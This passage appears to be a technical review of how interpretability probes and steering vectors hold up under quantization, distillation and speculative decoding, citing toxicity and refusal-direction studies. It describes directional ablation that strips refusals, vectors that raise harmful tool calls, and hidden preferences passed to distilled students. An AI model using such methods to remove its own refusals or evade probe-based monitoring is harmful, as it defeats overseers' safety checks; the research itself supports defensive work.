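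Suppose 75% of toxic tokens lie in a cluster centered at (0, 0) and 25% in one centered at (4, 0). Their non-toxic partner clusters have the same relative sizes and are centered at (0, 2) and (4, 4). The displacements are (0, 2) and (0, 4), so a token near the second cluster moves about twice as far as a token near the first. Weighted by cluster size, the displacements average (0, 2.5). The overall toxic mean is (1, 0) and the non-toxic mean is (1, 2.5), so the difference of means is also (0, 2.5). Makarov proves that the two always agree, however the clusters are paired. A clustered map therefore only redistributes the same average displacement among clusters, and it steers differently from the difference of means only to the extent that tokens draw on the clusters unequally.

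At strength 3 and full precision, difference-of-means steering cut mean toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite. A map with 32 clusters cut it further, to about 0.015 and 0.020. The table shows how much less toxicity remained with this map than with difference-of-means steering at the same precision.

| Model version and source of the map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
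|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16% less | 39% less | 29% less | 61% less |
| INT8, transferred | 15% less | 29% less | 25% less | 60% less |
| NF4, transferred | 13% less | 46% less | 24% less | 56% less |
| NF4, refitted | 20% less | 36% less | 25% less | 57% less |

The clustered map kept its advantage in every row, and at strength 3 it cut the quantized models' toxicity by 88% to 92% compared with no steering. Transferred maps did better than refitted ones in one of the four NF4 comparisons and slightly worse in the other three, which is roughly consistent with the choice making little difference.

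The size of the clustered map's advantage depends partly on the classifier. toxic-bert was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to build the maps. Two classifiers trained on other data also showed the advantage on Granite, but on Gemma only one did, and only at strength 3. A different map, which pushed every token almost identically, also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means at that strength. So the clustered map's gain may come as much from a better single direction as from treating tokens differently. Neither doubt affects the comparison between transferred and refitted maps.

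Makarov also measured how far quantization moves the maps. Refitting a clustered map on the NF4 model moved its average push by 11% to 13% of the push's length, almost exactly as far as the difference of means moved. These maps varied the push only mildly between tokens. For the more selective 32-cluster maps, the shift was 11% to 16%. INT8 moved the average push by 2% to 3%. The difference of means at NF4 kept a cosine of 0.993 to 0.996 with the original, an angle of 5° to 7°.

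A shift of 12% only means something next to the shift that refitting causes anyway. Makarov refitted the maps at full precision, either restarting the clustering from a different random state or using a random 80% of the examples. The NF4 shift was two to four times as large as this refitting noise. But an 80% sample shares most of its data with the full set. If v is the variance of one example and N the number of examples, the two averages differ with variance

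(1/0.8 − 1) × v/N = 0.25 v/N

while averages from two entirely separate sets of N examples differ with variance 2v/N. That is eight times as much, so separate sets would move the average √8, or about 2.8, times as far. On this scale the NF4 shift is 0.7 to 1.5 times the noise. Switching to NF4 changes the vector about as much as collecting a new set of comments would.

Makarov tested transfer directly by comparing transferred and refitted versions of four kinds of steering on the two NF4 models, at three strengths each, for 24 comparisons in total. For the difference of means, the 32-cluster map and a milder clustered map, toxicity never differed significantly between the two versions after a correction for the number of tests. For the nearly uniform map, the transferred version was significantly better in four of six comparisons. That map's average push shifted a lot with any refit, even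 at full precision, so this result probably reflects an unstable fitting method rather than a benefit of transfer.

As Makarov points out, a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that transferring a vector adds no toxicity, but the confidence intervals limit how much it could add. At their upper ends, transferring one of the three stable kinds adds at most 14% of the toxicity that difference-of-means steering leaves at full precision. On Granite at strength 3, that is 14% of 0.050, or 0.007, while the unsteered model scores 0.213. Even in this worst case, the old vector would reduce toxicity nearly as much as a new one. At strength 1, where steering leaves much more toxicity, the same bound allows an extra 0.017.

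Makarov found one sign that transferring a map instead of refitting it may have a hidden drawback. On Granite at strength 2, the transferred 32-cluster map produced more repetitive text than the refitted one, with a share of distinct four-word sequences that was lower by 0.029. This was the only one of the 24 comparisons in which refitting produced significantly less repetition.

Toxicity scores need such a companion measure because ruined text is rarely toxic. When Makarov paired the clusters more loosely, so that each toxic cluster moved toward roughly the same point, the steered models began to write strings of repeated fragments at strength 3. On Granite, the loose pairing had already improved the toxicity score by 36% at strength 2. On Gemma, perplexity fell from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3 even though the text got worse, because loops of short words are easy for another language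 model to predict.

NF4 also raised the toxicity of the unsteered models, by 12% on Granite and 8% on Gemma, though only the Granite increase was significant after correction. An operator who compares the steered NF4 model with the original unquantized model would therefore underestimate how much the steering vector reduces toxicity.

### The refusal direction under compression

Researchers have studied refusal more than sentiment or toxicity because a single direction largely controls it in many chat models. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) recomputed this direction after compressing Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used two quantization methods, AWQ and the 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes, and two pruning methods, which set the less important weights to zero.

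| Compression | Cosine with the original direction, Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit bitsandbytes | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Pruning | 0.337 to 0.539 | 0.732 to 0.902 |

The search for the best vector covered layers and token positions. The best layer and position were the same in the quantized models as in the original, but one or both usually changed in the pruned models.

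They checked the new directions with two interventions. Adding the direction made the compressed models refuse harmless requests. Removing it made them answer many more harmful ones. The removal, called directional ablation, subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction r, where r has length 1:

h ← h − (r·h) r

For example, with r = (1, 0), an activation of (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). Ablation has no strength to set, so it avoids the calibration problem of added vectors. It also tolerates a small error in the direction. If the removed direction has a cosine of 0.965 with the correct one, as Varshney measured for plain 4-bit rounding, ablation leaves 1 − 0.965², or about 7%, of the signal along the correct direction.

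Chhabra and Khalili used directions refitted on each compressed model for these checks. Varshney tested whether directions from the full-precision model transfer, applying them to Qwen2.5-1.5B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and generating 45,000 answers. Ablation suppressed a large part of the refusals at every precision. Varshney withholds the exact rates because refusals were identified using a list of stock phrases that hasn't yet been checked against human judgment. The result supports transfer, but without the rates it can't show whether the effect was weaker at 4 bits than at 8 or 16.

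Varshney also argues that the cosine of 0.996 does not prove the direction survived, because the sampling noise depends on the number of prompts, which Varshney says is unreported. But Chhabra and Khalili describe a set of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for finding the direction. With that many prompts, Varshney's formula gives an expected cosine of 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how one extrapolates the separation measured on Qwen to the wider Llama-2-7B, and the published 0.996 is above both.

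So the quantized direction agrees with the original more closely than expected for two independent samples from one model. This doesn't rule out a small rotation, because both models ran on the same prompts, which cancels much of the sampling noise. But a cosine similarity of 0.996 is an angle of only 5°, with a perpendicular component 9% of the vector's length, and a rotation this small should hardly matter for steering.

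Chhabra and Khalili argue that the intact direction explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. But some of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ models kept the direction and still stopped refusing many harmful requests, so an intact direction isn't enough to preserve refusals. A model refuses only if a harmful request moves its activations far enough along the direction and the later layers respond as before, and the cosine measures neither. Adding the refusal vector might restore the lost refusals in those models, but none of these studies tried it.

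The nearest thing to such a repair is Chhabra and Khalili's treatment of the pruned models. They took the refusal direction of the original model and edited the weight matrices W that write to the residual stream at one layer:

W ← W + α r rᵀW

If r has length 1, this multiplies the part of each output along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. With α set to 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention, the edit strengthened the refusal signal from that layer by 1% to 2%. In the most successful case, it reduced a pruned Llama-2-7B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 17% to about 10%. Across the pruned models and types of attack, attack success rates fell by up to 41% in relative terms, but they didn't change in three cases and rose slightly in one. Most of the test sets were small, so individual figures are rough.

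The transferred direction still had an effect in a model whose own refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the original. This suggests that a steering direction can remain useful after much larger changes than 8-bit or 4-bit quantization causes, although a 1% change in one layer's output is a gentle test. Chhabra and Khalili didn't apply the edit to the quantized models.

### Larger models and other formats

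The comparisons with full precision all used models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. There is evidence that steering works on larger models at 4 bits, but not of how it compares with steering at full precision. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, both in NF4, to examine themselves, and steered them toward words about their own processing. With 200 runs per model, half of them steered, the vector had a moderate effect, 0.59 standard deviations in the result that Dadfar highlights. Steering again had a usable range, with strengths of 2.0 to 2.6 working best and the text losing coherence from about 3.5. Dadfar ran no full-precision batch, so the experiment can't show whether the 70B model needed a different strength because of NF4.

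The range of formats is just as narrow. Both main studies used bitsandbytes, which is convenient for research, but large serving systems more often run FP8, AWQ or GPTQ. In bitsandbytes, NF4 rounds only the weights, while the 8-bit mode, LLM.int8(), also multiplies most activation columns in 8 bits, as Makarov notes. Bhandari and Wade describe both of their schemes as rounding only the weights. If they used LLM.int8(), as their description suggests, their INT8 results also reflect the effects of 8-bit activations and are somewhat more relevant to production formats such as W8A8 than Bhandari and Wade claim.

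Chhabra and Khalili show that a refitted refusal vector works on a 7-billion-parameter model quantized with AWQ. They give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean 8 bits for a 16-bit model, though AWQ usually uses 4. For GPTQ, there are cosine similarities from Kadadekar but no steering results, and for FP8 there are neither. Judging from how the formats work, the NF4 results are a reasonable guide to the better 4-bit methods, which limit rounding error at least as well, and the INT8 results are a reasonable guide to FP8.

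Quantizing activations to 4 bits could make a steering vector's effect weaker and more erratic. With weight-only quantization, the engine adds the vector in 16 bits and passes the sum to the next layer in 16 bits. Four-bit activation quantization rounds that sum before the next layer's matrices use it, and outliers can make the rounding steps so large that every entry below half the typical size, and many larger ones, become zero. A steering vector half as long as the residual stream, spread evenly over its entries, changes each one by half the typical size. Entries that were close to zero would then still round to zero, and the change to them would be lost. Entries near a rounding boundary would instead jump a whole step, so the vector would keep some of its effect. A rotation that spreads out the outliers should prevent most of these errors. If the method leaves the residual stream rotated,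 as QuaRot does, the developer has to rotate the steering vector too, just like a probe.

A quantized key-value cache could also interfere with steering, because steering a layer changes the keys and values that all later layers store. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that in eight of nine models, rounding the keys alone caused 76% to 102% of the loss of refusals caused by rounding both keys and values. Keys determine which earlier tokens a new token attends to, so rounding them could redirect attention even if the steering vector itself were unchanged. None of the steering experiments above used a quantized cache.

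## Probes and steering vectors after distillation

Distillation usually trains a student model only to produce outputs similar to its teacher's, whereas quantization approximates the original model's computations. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained its smaller models to predict the probabilities a larger teacher assigns to each next token. NVIDIA's Minitron method, described in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), likewise compares only the output scores of teacher and student. Neither objective includes the hidden activations, so a student could match its teacher's outputs perfectly and still represent everything in different directions.

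### Same outputs, different coordinates

For example, a teacher model might have a hidden state h of two numbers, equal to (3, 2) for a harmful text and (1, 1) for a harmless one. The next layer computes h₁ + 2h₂, which is 7 for the harmful text and 3 for the harmless one. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) scores the two texts 3 and 1, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

If we rotate the hidden space by 90°, so that (h₁, h₂) becomes (−h₂, h₁), the two texts' hidden states become (−2, 3) and (−1, 1). If we also rotate the next layer's weights, from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), the outputs are still 7 and 3. But the old probe now scores the harmful text −2 and the harmless one −1, so it flags neither and ranks the harmless text as more harmful.

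Every such rotation gives the same outputs and the same training loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the teacher's coordinates. An operator who rotates a model for quantization knows the rotation and can apply it to the probe. With a distilled student, the rotation is unknown, and the two models rarely differ by a rotation alone. Whether the teacher's directions survive in the student depends largely on the student's initial weights.

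| Starting point of the student | Does an old probe have the right number of weights? |
|---|---|
| A new network with its own architecture | Usually not |
| An existing base model, fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | The base model's probe does, but the teacher's usually doesn't |
| The teacher itself, with layers or dimensions removed | Yes, if only layers were removed |

Apparently, no published experiment has applied a teacher's own probe, unchanged, to a student distilled from that teacher. The closest direct test uses the base model's probe.

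### A student with its own architecture

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M, a small open model with a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, into five students with widths from 128 to 1,024. A probe trained on the teacher would have the right dimensions for only the widest student.

The researchers trained new probes on the teacher and three of the students for six properties, such as whether a text is in French, contains code or is about sports. Accuracy changed by an average of 1.27 percentage points. Even in the student with a width of 128, the sports probe lost just 2.4 points, and the code probe gained 2.9.

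Finer distinctions probably fare worse. Sarkar and Deka estimate how many sparse-autoencoder features a student of width d can hold as

capacity = d / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

where α is the share of the time that a typical feature is inactive. They measured α = 0.992 in the teacher, which gives about 27 features per dimension. The narrowest student could then hold about 3,400 of the teacher's 28,700 features. This is a prediction from theory, and they didn't check which features disappeared. Their six properties are also easy ones, since a word count would probably detect French or legal text. A new probe for a subtle property, such as deception, might find much less to read in a narrow student.

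### A student built on an existing base

DeepSeek made its R1-distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama base models on 800,000 samples curated with R1, its large reasoning model. The distilled models keep the width, depth and tokenizer of their base models, so probes from the base models can still be applied to them. Tsatsos tested four of the distilled models with the harmful-request probes that also transferred to instruction-tuned models. The table shows AUC on XSTest.

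| Base model | Base probe on the base | Same probe on the student | New probe on the student | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The frozen probe lost at most 0.011. Training a new one would have gained between 0.006 and 0.033. On OR-Bench, the frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

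Tsatsos also built directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and these turned by similar amounts, so the rotation of the safe-to-unsafe direction isn't specific to harm. If the examples were spread equally in every direction, angles this large would leave the old probe with 82% to 86% of the separation a new probe could achieve, but it kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation may therefore lie in directions that don't affect the probe's output, though four models are too few to be sure.

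These results cover one property and one distillation recipe, and they provide no evidence about probes trained on R1. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and there is no reason to expect that training a small Qwen model on R1's written answers would reproduce R1's internal directions.

Steering works on the same distilled models. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues had three R1-distilled models solve 500 tasks and used GPT-4o to label sentences in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. They computed difference-of-means vectors for these behaviors from each model's own activations. On 50 new tasks, adding a behavior's vector made that behavior more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common. Because they computed every vector after distillation,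 their results show that distilled models can be steered but not whether a vector computed before distillation would still work.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether a steering vector from a base model still works after distillation. They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version and computed a backtracking vector from each, using tokens shortly before the reasoning changed course. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42°. The base model's vector still made the distilled model backtrack about as often as the distilled model's own vector did.

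Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so a developer who tested the vector only on that model would have wrongly discarded it. The direction was also a poor probe, since it was active through much of the text and didn't track backtracking cleanly. A direction can thus work for steering but not for probing in the same student, and an operator who needs both has to test both.

### How far vectors travel within a model family

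Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, compared transfer across more kinds of fine-tuning, although none of their models was an R1-distilled student. They trained steering vectors at every layer with reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, then moved them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. They report

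relative gain = (score with borrowed vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

If a model scores 20 without steering, 40 with its own vectors and 35 with borrowed ones, the relative gain is 15/20, or 0.75.

| Family | Base to instruct | Instruct to base | Base to math | Math to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
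| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested |

Steering vectors from a base model kept more than half their benefit in the instruction-tuned version, but about a third in the mathematical version. The worst transfer, from the mathematical to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, had a relative gain of −0.34, meaning the model did worse with the transferred vectors than with no steering. Vectors can therefore fail to transfer even between models with the same dimensions and base model.

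Some of the successful transfer may also come from word preferences. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a steering vector at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answers with "To", and adding that word to the prompt recovered about three-quarters of the vector's benefit. Related models share a vocabulary, so a vector like this could transfer even if their deeper representations had diverged.

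### When the teacher is steered

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student distilled from a steered teacher can absorb the steering vector. In their main experiments, a system prompt gave the teacher a preference, such as loving cats, and the teacher wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned another copy of the same starting model on 10,000 of the outputs. The student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and it began to express the preference. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

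The same happened when they steered the teacher directly, even with random vectors, although those gave the student no recognizable trait. The effect was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the student's weights instead of a low-rank adapter. The hidden preferences also did not transfer between different models. This fits the rotation example, because two models that started from different weights have no common set of directions.

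If this also holds for ordinary distillation data, a student distilled from a steered teacher may already behave as if steered. Adding the teacher's vector would then steer it twice, so the developer should measure the student's behavior without the vector before choosing a steering strength.

### Pruned students

A pruned student starts with weights from its teacher, so it is the most likely of the three kinds of student to keep the teacher's directions. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a current example in which Mistral repeatedly removed layers and hidden dimensions from a larger model and trained the smaller model by distillation.

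If a developer removes a block of layers, the layers before it compute exactly what they did in the teacher until distillation changes their weights, so a frozen probe there would give the same scores on the same text. The layers after the removed block receive inputs they weren't trained on. Probes from the removed layers have to move to a neighboring layer, where their directions may not fit the activations. If the developer removes hidden dimensions by deleting coordinates, they can also delete the matching entries of the probe's weight vector w, but the score loses whatever those entries contributed.

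*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which lost half its layers and was then distilled from the unpruned model on about 94 billion tokens. The student still solved only 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half the unpruned model's accuracy. A student that reasons so differently may also represent its reasoning differently, but no one seems to have run the unpruned model's probes on it.

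Experiments on pruning without this long retraining give conflicting results about how stable directions are. In Chhabra and Khalili's pruned Llama-2-7B models, the refusal direction was far from the original. By contrast, *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that a direction separating repetitive reasoning from committing to an answer was very similar across differently pruned versions of a model. The researchers computed one vector at an intermediate level of pruning and used it at every other level.

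### Translating between two models

When the old probe doesn't fit, an operator can fit a map from paired activations, as in Duan's realignment, but between models of different widths. If a matrix M and a constant c turn the student's activation h′ into an estimate of the teacher's, the old probe's score is

w·(Mh′ + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary probe with the student's width. The operator can compute Mᵀw once, so the map adds no computation during serving. Suppose the teacher's probe is w = (0.5, 1, 2), and M turns a student state (p, q) into (p, q, p + q). The translated probe is Mᵀw = (2.5, 3). For h′ = (1, 2), applying w to Mh′ and applying Mᵀw to h′ both give 8.5 before adding the constants.

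Using a teacher's steering vector in the student requires a map from teacher activations to student activations. The vector is a difference between two activations, so the map's constant term cancels and only its matrix is applied.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) fitted maps of this kind between related models. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to translated activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Steering vectors that change the response language transferred less reliably between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The vectors for some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, with better results for more common languages.

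*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that Google distilled both of these Gemma models from the 27B version. The maps therefore connect two students of one teacher. This is close to the case that matters here, but easier in one respect because both students learned from the same outputs.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), Bello, Das and colleagues used the same pair of models and found that a vector translated in either direction suppressed refusals about as well as one computed in the receiving model. They scored only 15 responses at each steering strength, so they could have missed a moderate difference. They also describe a related study by Oozeer and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), which mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones.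 That study fitted its maps on the same data as its steering vectors, whereas Bello and colleagues fitted theirs on general text.

Results on larger models are uneven. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) moved a direction associated with harmful tool calls from a smaller model to a larger related model, using a map fitted only on harmless inputs. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful calls.

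| Pair | Translated vector, pushing toward harm | Larger model's own vector, pushing toward harm | Translated vector, pushing away from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | none selected |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The steering strengths were chosen separately for each vector, so the columns don't isolate the quality of the translation. On Llama, the translated vector raised harmful calls by 27.5 points, but a control direction built from shuffled labels raised them by 46.5, so the increase is poor evidence that the map preserved the intended meaning. The reduction is more useful for safety, but its size ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the calls. The Ministral pair comes closest to a pruned teacher and student, and its effects were small.

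### Retraining or mapping

| | Train a new probe on the student | Fit a map from paired activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled examples, often a few hundred | Unlabelled texts, often many more |
| Models needed | The student | The student and the original, with access to both sets of activations |
| Work for each further probe | New training, with its own labels | One matrix multiplication |
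| Main weakness | Rare behaviors may have too few examples | Errors in the map are added to those of the old probe |

For a few probes on user prompts, retraining is simpler than fitting a map between the two models' activations, because it can reuse the old labelled prompts. Tsatsos's probes needed only 450 prompts. A probe on the smaller Gemma model has 2,304 weights, while a full map between the two Gemma models has more than 8 million entries. Bello and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens to fit that map. Bonás and colleagues reduced the number of values to fit by first compressing each model's activations to 256 dimensions.

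Retraining is harder when the probe detects the model's own behavior, because labels on the teacher's answers don't describe the student's, and a well-behaved student may supply few positive examples. In one of Bonás and colleagues' validation sets, Qwen3.5-9B made only 2 harmful tool calls in 2,560 responses. As a partial remedy, they took labels from an NF4-quantized copy of the model, which made more harmful calls, and combined them with activations from the 16-bit model. The resulting steering vectors worked about as well as those based on the 16-bit model's own behavior.

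A map suits an operator who has many probes or has lost the original labels. Matching activations token by token requires both models to split text into tokens the same way, which is true within the Qwen or Llama families but not between R1 and its students. Pairing one averaged activation per text would avoid this requirement but would give fewer training pairs. The operator still needs some labelled examples from the student to set the threshold, and a map can't recover information that the student never learned to represent.

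A developer who controls the distillation could also train the student's hidden states to match the teacher's. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) includes this method as one of its baselines. If the models' widths differ, the training needs a projection between them, which the developer could keep and use to map probes from one model to the other. Whether a frozen probe survives this kind of distillation is untested.

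## Speculative decoding with a monitored or steered model

Unlike quantization and distillation, speculative decoding doesn't change the model that a probe or steering vector works on. It adds a small draft model that guesses the next few tokens for the target model to check. A steered target still samples tokens with the same probabilities as it would without the draft model, but it rejects more of the guesses, so generation slows down. Probes still get correct activations for the text users see, but they also get activations from rejected guesses.

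### How the engine accepts or replaces a draft

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the standard procedure. One round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one after another. At each position it gives every possible token a probability q.
2. The target model processes the last confirmed token and all k drafted tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities p at k + 1 positions.
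3. Going from left to right, the engine accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, it samples one extra token from the target's last distribution.

A round therefore yields between 1 and k + 1 tokens. When the GPU has spare computing capacity, a round takes little longer than an ordinary decoding step, because reading the weights from memory takes most of the time. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter translation and summarization model two to three times as fast. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

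Suppose the next word can be "Sure", "Yes" or "Sorry". The drafter's probabilities are q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the target's are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The engine always accepts a drafted "Sure" or "Sorry", and accepts "Yes" 75% of the time. Accepted drafts therefore give "Sure" 50% of the time, "Yes" 30% and "Sorry" 10%. In the other 10% of cases, the engine rejects "Yes" and always replaces it with "Sure", the only word with p greater than q. This brings "Sure" to 60%, so the final probabilities match the target's exactly.

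This works for any p and q. If β is the acceptance rate, the probability that the engine outputs a token x is

min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − β) × [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / (1 − β) = p(x)

The first term covers accepted draft tokens, and the second covers the tokens that replace rejected ones. Chen and colleagues add that the guarantee holds "within hardware numerics", since rounding can differ slightly.

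### When the guarantee covers steering

The proof still holds when p comes from a modified model. If a hook adds a steering vector while the target model checks the draft tokens, p is the steered distribution, and the output follows it however much the draft model differs. Steering only the draft model changes the speed but not the output distribution.

The guarantee covers steering only if the hook acts on every position the target checks. In ordinary decoding, each request contributes one token per pass, so code that steers the last position steers every generated token. With four drafted tokens, each request contributes five positions. A hook that adds the vector only at the last position, like the one Bhandari and Wade used in their quantization experiments, would then steer only the extra token that follows a fully accepted draft. At an acceptance rate of 0.9, that is about one output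 token in six.

The engine also has to apply the exact acceptance rule. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *EAGLE-3* that some faster methods, such as Medusa, relax the rule when sampling and so lose the guarantee. Suppose steering changes the target's probabilities to p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), making "Sorry" the most likely word, and the engine accepts any drafted token with a target probability of at least 0.2. It would then accept whichever of the three words the drafter proposed, so the output would follow the drafter's probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the steering would have no effect. This is an extreme case, but any relaxed rule favors the drafter's choices, and an ordinary drafter imitates the unsteered model.

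### How much speed steering costs

The acceptance rate is the overlap between the two distributions:

β = Σ min(p, q)

In the example, the unsteered target has an overlap of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 with the drafter. The steered target has an overlap of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If every drafted token has the same independent chance of acceptance, Leviathan and colleagues show that the average yield per target pass is

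(1 − β^(k+1)) / (1 − β)

The table applies this to four drafted tokens. The speed calculation assumes that one run of the draft model takes 5% as long as one run of the target. Leviathan and colleagues estimated this ratio at 2% to 11% for the draft models of their translation and summarization model.

| | Unsteered, β = 0.9 | Steered, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per target pass | 4.1 | 2.3 |
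| Speed relative to ordinary decoding | 3.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Target's arithmetic per output token, relative to ordinary decoding | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

Steering removes much of the benefit in this example, but the steered model is still almost twice as fast as it would be without a drafter. In general, some draft length gives a speed-up if the acceptance rate is higher than the drafter's relative running time. Leviathan and colleagues' translation model ran 1.25 times as fast with a trivial drafter that looked up common word pairs, even though the acceptance rate was only about 0.2.

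These results depend on spare arithmetic capacity, which a busy server may not have. At a batch size of 64, Li and colleagues' drafter raised throughput in SGLang by 38%, far less than it sped up single requests. A drop in acceptance could therefore make speculation slower than ordinary decoding on a heavily loaded server.

Steering probably doesn't lower acceptance equally everywhere. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, give a formula that allows a different rate at each position. For three drafted tokens, the expected number of accepted ones is

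a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃

because a token counts only if the engine has accepted all the tokens before it. With four drafted tokens and a rate of 0.9 at three of the positions, a rate of 0.3 at the fourth position reduces the yield from 4.1 tokens per pass to 3.7. The same low rate at the first position reduces it to 2.0. A refusal vector may matter mainly at the start of an answer, since a drafter that has already seen "Sorry, I can't" will tend to continue the refusal. A vector that changes the style of every sentence could reduce acceptance throughout.

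Steering affects acceptance more abruptly under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. The engine then accepts a drafted token only if it matches the target's top choice, so weak steering that leaves the top choice unchanged does not affect acceptance. In the example, the steered target's top choice is "Sorry" and the drafter's is "Sure". If the drafter also picks its top choice, the engine would reject its token every time at that position.

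All of these figures for steering follow from the algorithm. Apparently, nobody has published a measurement of how steering the target changes the acceptance rate. The measurement would be easy, because the engine already counts the tokens it accepts. An operator could run the same prompts at several steering strengths and compare the acceptance rates.

vLLM's *Speculative Decoding Guide* for Huawei's Ascend chips describes a newer option that uses the drafter's confidence to decide how much of each draft to check. Steering could make this option work badly, because a drafter trained on an unsteered target may still assign high confidence to tokens that the steered target rejects. The engine would then keep checking long drafts that fail.

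### Drafters that read the target's hidden states

A separate draft model takes only the text so far as input, while an EAGLE-3 drafter also takes the target model's hidden states. Steering the target therefore changes the EAGLE-3 drafter's input.

During the target's pass, the engine records each token's residual-stream vector at a low, a middle and a high layer. The drafter joins the three vectors and compresses them to the width of one. It adds the embedding of the token just sampled, passes the result through a single transformer layer and predicts the next token. The target hasn't yet processed this drafted token, so the drafter predicts the second one using its own output from the previous step in place of the target's hidden states. Li and colleagues trained the drafter on several such steps in a row so it could cope with its own imperfect outputs, and reached speed-ups of up to 6.5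 times.

If a developer adds a steering vector halfway up the target, the states at higher layers include its effects, so the drafter gets information that could help it predict the steered model's output. But the drafter was trained on text and hidden states from the unsteered target, so a strong vector could produce states unlike any in its training data and lead to poor guesses. Any adjustment the drafter makes for steering could also fade over the course of a draft, since later steps rely increasingly on the drafter's own outputs.

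A drafter may still work when the hidden states change moderately. vLLM gives an example pairing an EAGLE-3 drafter trained on the 16-bit Qwen3-8B with an FP8 version of the same model, but reports no acceptance rates. EAGLE 3.1, released in May 2026, normalizes the states the drafter receives to make it more robust, according to vLLM's *speculative decoding* page. Normalization could compensate for a steering vector that increases the residual stream's norm, but not for a change in its direction.

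The closest experimental evidence is in *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer, 2026). Its method, SD², steers only the drafter. After each verification pass, SD² takes the target's hidden states from three layers at the point where the draft ended and converts them into a vector g. It then adds a linear function of g inside every MLP of the drafter while the drafter generates its next eight tokens. This is meant to give the drafter information about upcoming tokens that the target's states already contain.

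The table shows the average number of tokens per target pass for SD², the original drafter, and a drafter distilled from the target. The averages cover five tasks with ordinary sampling.

| Target and drafter | Original drafter | Distilled drafter | SD² | Speed of SD² relative to the original drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
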